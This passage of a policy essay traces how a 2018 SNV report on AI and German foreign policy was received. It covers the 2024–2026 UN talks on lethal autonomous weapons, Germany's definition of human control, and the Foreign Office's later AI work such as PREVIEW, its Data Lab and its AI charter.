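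The expert group received a new mandate, for 2024 to 2026, to draft elements of a possible set of rules. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, describes a two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrict the rest by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use. This approach covers only part of the SNV proposal, which also called for export controls and for safeguards designed with companies.

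In September 2026 the group agreed on a non-binding text after negotiating through the night. The United States and Russia had pressed for weaker wording until the end. According to Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, the delegates removed a reference to ethical standards, an explicit reference to human rights and a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. They also weakened or deleted guidance on applying existing law, for example on whether a weapon needs a new legal review after a software update.

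On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to begin negotiations. Nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Scott and colleagues had singled out China and Russia as the powers whose agreement would be crucial. They had not expected the United States to be one of the main obstacles, probably because they believed that American law already required humans to make lethal decisions.

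The vote also suggests a limit to public diplomacy, the tool the report proposed for establishing norms against autonomous killing. In a British survey that Løvold cites, 94 per cent of respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, was behind the survey, so the figure may be too high. Whatever the true level of support, the opposition comes from a few governments that foreign public opinion does not easily influence.

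The CCW members met for their next review conference in Geneva in November. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 21 November, a day after the conference was due to end, the 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028, but without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Løvold reports that Russia and the United States had both made clear before the conference that they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

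Schialer's 2028 deadline remained, but without the commitment to a protocol. States that want a treaty can judge by then whether the CCW is still worth their time.

Foreign ministries could instead negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A ban without these three countries could still stigmatise autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the militaries best able to build them. "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" made agreement among the major powers the goal and did not address what a ministry should do if those powers refused.

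### Germany's position in the talks

Germany has supported both a treaty and considerable freedom for its own armed forces. In 2017 it joined France in proposing a non-binding political declaration. Fersen (2026) writes in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that by 2024 the government favoured a binding CCW protocol. In April 2026 the government told parliament that it wanted to ban only fully autonomous systems beyond human control, so weapons with autonomous functions under human control would remain legal.

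How much this ban would cover depends on the definition of control. A defence ministry policy on AI, which took effect on 9 April 2026, states that human control is not the same as human interaction and that not every use of a weapon requires a person to intervene. Germany and France consider human judgment sufficient if people understand the system, validate its rules of use, carry out the legal review and set the mission's goal, target types, duration and area. As Fersen objects, people then choose categories of target but not necessarily the individual the weapon attacks. The German position on this point is close to the American directive, although Germany wants binding international rules and the United States does not.

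The same policy defines the weapons that Germany wants to outlaw, in wording that the defence ministry agreed with the Foreign Office. The definition covers only weapons that are intended mainly to use lethal force against people alone and that perceive, assess, decide, act, evaluate and learn without any human influence or control. Fersen asks which existing or planned weapon would meet all of these conditions. A weapon designed to destroy tanks, for example, would fall outside the definition however independently it operated.

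Germany has drawn a red line, as Scott and colleagues advised governments to do, but it seems that line will restrict very few weapons. The definition excludes far more than missile defence, for which there is a reasonable case because it often has to react faster than a person can. Even Rohrbach, who wants strict rules, accepts that missile defence systems can protect civilians. Frank Sauer and Vanessa Vohs of the Bundeswehr University in Munich welcomed the defence ministry's policy as up to date.

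Germany joined the September consensus. Later that month, Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen* that Germany was also pressing other states for more leeway on autonomous weapons. But the Left party called on the government to work for a binding ban and regulation, in a motion described in the Bundestag's *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026). During the Geneva conference, the legal scholar Christian Marxsen also urged Germany to campaign hard for international regulation. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026), he argued that states still had to define more precisely what human control means.

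## How the report was received and what followed

Few people seem to have discussed the SNV report in public. The Living Library, a digest of research on governance, posted its abstract, as did a public diplomacy blog on 9 February 2018. Ludwig Siegele of *The Economist* and Corneliu Bjola, who heads a research group on digital diplomacy at Oxford, did more than repost it. The Foreign Office showed more interest and helped to fund a follow-up project at SNV. The ministry has since built up its own work on AI, some of which closely resembles what the report advised, but there is little evidence that the report prompted it.

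### Siegele's article

*Eine Frage der Zeit* (Siegele, 2018) discussed AI in *Internationale Politik*, a German foreign policy magazine, under the report's three headings: autonomous weapons, the economy, and democracy and society. The English version, *Everything is AI*, appeared in Berlin Policy Journal. Siegele credited SNV, borrowed its phrase "Snowden contradictions" and gave the same wrong date as the report for China's target. Neither version mentions that he had attended the SNV workshop. The article shows that the report's ideas reached a wider audience, but because he had attended, it doesn't show what an independent reader thought of them.

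Unlike Scott and colleagues, Siegele thought fears of mass job losses were probably exaggerated, and he cited a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could fully automate only 5 per cent of occupations. He also gave more space to how ministries could use AI themselves. Drawing on a Chatham House study, he listed modelling negotiations, predicting geopolitical events and checking compliance with arms control treaties.

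His advice was mostly domestic, because he believed that a good foreign policy on AI begins with a good policy at home. Germany was spending about €27 million a year on AI research and was too small to compete alone, so he wanted it to work through Europe, starting with France. He wrote that guidelines for action in foreign policy still had to be written, although the report had made eleven proposals for foreign ministries six months earlier. In the German text he seems to mean a counterpart to the national AI strategy that SNV had outlined in June, so he may only have wanted a plan for Germany, which the report did not offer.

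### Bjola's objection

In 2019, Bjola summarised the report's argument without judging it in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He was more critical in a longer paper of the same title for the Emirates Diplomatic Academy (Bjola, 2020). He credited the report with clearly distinguishing the goals of foreign policy from the responses of diplomats, but objected that it "fails to properly explain" how ministries could develop those responses.

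Bjola's objection depends on how he separates foreign policy from diplomacy. He treats foreign policy as the strategy a state chooses to pursue its interests, such as which alliances to join or trade agreements to negotiate, and diplomacy as the process of carrying out that strategy through representation, communication and negotiation. He combines this distinction with a scheme from DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats, in which AI can be a topic for diplomats, a tool for them, or a force that changes the world they work in. He assigns the tool to diplomacy and the other two to foreign policy.

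By this standard the report contains very little about diplomacy. Scott and colleagues devote one sentence of their toolbox to using machine learning on embassy reports, and elsewhere warn briefly about bias in AI tools for development aid. Bjola preferred a report by the Center for a New American Security, which described how AI could lower language barriers, protect embassies with image recognition and detect the misuse of aid money. He had introduced that report with the words "in the same vein" in 2019, but changed them to "by contrast" in 2020.

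Bjola's own paper shows what he found missing. He assesses diplomatic tasks by how routine the decisions are, what analysis they need and what kind of knowledge they involve. He concludes that AI suits consular services and international negotiations better than crisis management or public diplomacy. In one of his invented cases, a consulate with a growing backlog trains a system on five years of applications to predict its busiest months. A ministry could turn that into a pilot project fairly directly, but it could not do the same with the advice to draw red lines.

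But Bjola's boundary seems too strict. AI is the topic when diplomats negotiate limits on autonomous weapons, and his own definition of diplomacy includes negotiation. Scott and colleagues were writing mainly about such work. They also called their paper a "jumping off point for policy planning" and their blueprint "modest in scope by intent", so they could fairly reply that they never promised finished procedures. Their planning cycle is at least a general account of how to develop a response, although a worked example would have answered most of Bjola's objection.

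### SWP's parallel paper

Dickow and Jacob wrote about the same subject at SWP in May 2018, but focused more on rules for AI than on how a ministry should organise itself. They do not mention the SNV report, so their paper is not a reply to it.

They argued that AI needs regulation wherever states or companies use it in politically sensitive areas. They drew guidance from existing international law, citing the rights to equal treatment, due process and privacy for policing and the courts, and humanitarian law for the armed forces. They said that governments and companies should disclose where and why they use AI, that people should be able to check its results, and that humans should remain responsible for what it does. They rejected making AI systems themselves legally liable.

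Dickow and Jacob's main example is an imaginary company that sells software for planning a German military mission from satellite images. An independent body would first have to check whether the training data suited the task. Commanders on the ground would then confirm or correct the system's results in every case and document how they did so. Dickow and Jacob insist that where decisions have serious consequences, human control has to mean more than clicking yes or no on a screen.

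The SNV report's red lines lack this kind of detail. The same standard applied to weapons would be stricter than the policy Germany adopted in 2026, which does not require people to approve each target. But the SWP paper contains much less on staff, embassies and outside partners, the topics on which the SNV report is most useful.

### The follow-up project

SNV continued its work in a project of the same name as the report, funded by the Foreign Office and Stiftung Mercator. Lorenz led the project and Kate Saslow managed it with him. SNV's publications include a comparison of national AI strategies from September 2018, memos on African AI and US federal policy from 2020, and a paper on technical standards from August 2021. Lorenz and Saslow also lectured on the subject in Frankfurt in February 2019, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Außenpolitik* (2019).

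The project soon turned to hardware, which the report had neglected. In *Demystifying AI & AI Companies* (July 2019), Lorenz and Saslow listed hardware, data, software and talent as the four inputs to machine learning, and suggested that embassies track where these are located. On its project page, SNV asked how dependence on foreign hardware would affect German and European companies. It also named export controls, investment screening and visa controls as tools that foreign policy officers had not yet applied to AI. The 2018 toolbox included none of these, although Scott and colleagues had already proposed criteria for foreign takeovers of AI firms.

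The 2018 report put AI ethics and human rights side by side. In the project's later paper *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, Saslow and Lorenz (2019) wanted the debate to focus on human rights, because these rest on widely accepted legal principles and place obligations on both states and companies.

The biggest change was the turn to technical standards. According to *AI Governance through Political Fora and Standards Developing Organizations*, The Living Library's summary of SNV's September 2020 paper, diplomats will not do enough to shape AI policy if they work only through political forums such as the UN and the OECD. They also need to deal with standards bodies such as ISO and the IEEE Standards Association.

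Lorenz (2021), in *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, explained that standards mattered because, under the European Commission's draft AI Act, a high-risk system that met harmonised standards would count as complying with the law's requirements. People who wrote a standard on fairness, for example, would therefore help to decide what the law meant in practice. Most people who wrote standards worked for companies. Few civil society groups could afford to take part in projects that could last for years, with meetings around the world.

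Lorenz proposed that diplomats first approach their national standards committees, because these committees know what is happening internationally and let civil servants join working groups. Ministries without enough staff could have embassies or outside analysts follow the work, and could pay for civil society groups to take part. He warned diplomats not to push too hard, because standards depend on consensus among companies and many of the experts already distrusted political involvement. Lorenz largely answers Bjola's objection, since he tells a ministry whom to approach, what resources it needs and where it will meet resistance.

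The 2021 paper also shows little sign of the report's influence. Three and a half years after the report, Lorenz found European foreign policy makers absent from AI standard-setting. Most European foreign ministries still did not treat technology as a high priority, and diplomats in charge of it lacked clear authority. He again asked for outside specialists, better training and more money.

### Forecasting crises

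Meanwhile the Foreign Office was building PREVIEW, a data tool for spotting political crises before they turn violent. Dickow and Jacob had described what was apparently the same system in May 2018, when the ministry was still setting it up and planned to begin with publicly available data. According to Mangelsdorf's Foreign Office slides, *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung* (2020), analysts watch indicators such as the protection of human rights and political participation for developments that could escalate a conflict, so that the government has more time to act.

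PeaceLab's *Crisis Early Warning* (2021) praised the ministry as a champion of data-driven conflict analysis but pointed out that early warning does not by itself prevent crises. A forecast is of little use unless somebody with authority acts on it, and PeaceLab wanted the next government to connect forecasting with political decisions. The SNV planning cycle has the same weakness, because it describes how a ministry learns but not who has to act on the lessons.

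PREVIEW resembles two of the report's recommendations: using machine learning inside ministries and creating risk profiles for economic instability. However, Scott and colleagues wanted algorithms to find patterns in embassy reports, while PREVIEW was to start with public data. Their risk profiles concerned unrest caused by automation, and PREVIEW looks for violent conflict whatever the cause.

The ministry has continued this work, hosting a two-day conference on data and AI in September 2025, according to the Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium on Crisis Early Warning* (2025). The *Symposium on Crisis Early Warning Programme* lists a speaker from the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, and a panel on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

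### The Data Lab and the AI charter

In 2021 the German government decided to set up data labs in all federal ministries. Raphael Leuner, a data scientist at the Foreign Office's lab, described its work at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026), the lab began by making it easier for government institutions to share data, and turned mostly to AI tools after ChatGPT appeared. Its staff develop these tools inside the ministry, working closely with the diplomats who use them, because a conventional two-year IT project is too slow. Diplomats use the tools mainly to analyse documents and support negotiations, where they have to work out other countries' positions from huge amounts of paperwork.

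The Data Lab is the closest the Foreign Office has come to following the report's advice. It brings in specialists who are not career diplomats and lets them work quickly. Leuner said that data scientists were still rare in foreign ministries, which suggests that few other ministries have gone as far. The lab also does the kind of work that Bjola found missing from the report, and negotiation is one of the two areas he thought most promising.

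The lab relies mainly on open-source technology, and Leuner was concerned that many of the leading open models now come from China. A ministry can run such a model on its own computers, so the developer cannot switch it off. But the ministry still depends on someone else to build the next one, a small example of the dependence the report warned about.

Training seems to have grown more slowly. The Auswärtiges Amt's *Foreign Policy and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes a one-day workshop that the lab helped run for 50 foreign policy professionals, half of them online. Hans-Christian Mangelsdorf, by then the ministry's Chief Data Scientist, gave the introduction. One event of this size falls far short of spreading technical knowledge through a whole diplomatic service.

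The Foreign Office has also adopted its own *KI-Charta für das Auswärtige Amt* (2025), which commits it to using AI lawfully, with people at the centre and with protection for fundamental and human rights. The charter is also meant to guide German diplomacy on AI, which is sensible because other governments are more likely to listen to a ministry that follows its own advice. It covers only civilian uses, so it does not help with the hardest question in the report, autonomous weapons. The ministry then revised its digital strategy for 2025 to 2029, partly because of advances in large AI models, as its *Digitalisierungsstrategie für das Auswärtige Amt* explains.

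In a Bundestag paper, some sceptical members of parliament asked whether the Foreign Office would achieve its aims if it based more decisions on AI and data analytics. They also complained in the paper about projects that allegedly stigmatise the AfD, a far-right party, so party politics clearly played a part. But Dickow and Jacob had raised a similar issue in 2018, writing that parliament must be able to see how the ministry uses AI and that foreign policy has traditionally escaped such scrutiny.

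### Diplomacy about AI

The Foreign Office now has a coordination staff for AI and digital technologies. It resembles the central team that Scott and colleagues were prepared to accept if other departments had experts too. Norman Schulz, who works there, described two UN initiatives on the same Delhi panel. Both came out of the Global Digital Compact: a scientific panel on AI, with two German experts, and a global dialogue on AI governance planned for Geneva in July 2026. Schulz considered them valuable because more than 100 countries belonged to none of the groups that had discussed AI governance before, such as the EU and the G7.

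This fits the report's advice to begin with expert groups and work slowly towards shared norms. It goes beyond the report in one respect, since Scott and colleagues focus mostly on like-minded allies and the major powers. Countries that buy AI from abroad will have to live with its effects, so there is a good case for including them early.

Germany has also worked with governments closer to its own views. In June 2025, a German representative joined a discussion of the Freedom Online Coalition's new statement on AI and human rights, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025). The coalition is a group of governments formed in 2011 to defend Internet freedom. The 2018 report had recommended building on partnerships from that period.

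### Did the report influence the Foreign Office?

There is good evidence that SNV and the Foreign Office were in contact, but not that the report changed policy. Four officials attended the workshop, and the ministry helped pay for later papers. In 2021 Lorenz thanked Nico Geide of the ministry's Policy Planning Unit for three years of insights into how policy works in practice, which describes what the think tank learned from the ministry. The ministry probably learned from the think tank too, but this is an inference, based on the likelihood that a planner who advises a project for three years reads its results.

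The individual cases are even weaker evidence of the report's influence. The ministry was already setting up its crisis-forecasting system four months after the report came out, so it must have started planning and budgeting earlier. The Data Lab came from a decision that covered every federal ministry, including those with no role in foreign policy.

The AI charter has at least one other possible source. In a later study of diplomacy and AI, SWP researchers recommended a "foreign policy data strategy" and guidelines for using AI in diplomacy. They had worked with the PREVIEW team on a pilot project, so their connection to the ministry was at least as direct as SNV's. After ChatGPT appeared, a foreign ministry also had plenty of reasons to take up AI without advice from either think tank.

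Seven years later, the report's argument still had to be made at the European level. In *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, the European foreign policy think tank ECFR responded to an American plan of July 2025 to export complete packages of AI technology, which would deepen allies' dependence on the United States. ECFR wanted the EU to develop its own AI foreign policy to protect itself against economic and security disruption.
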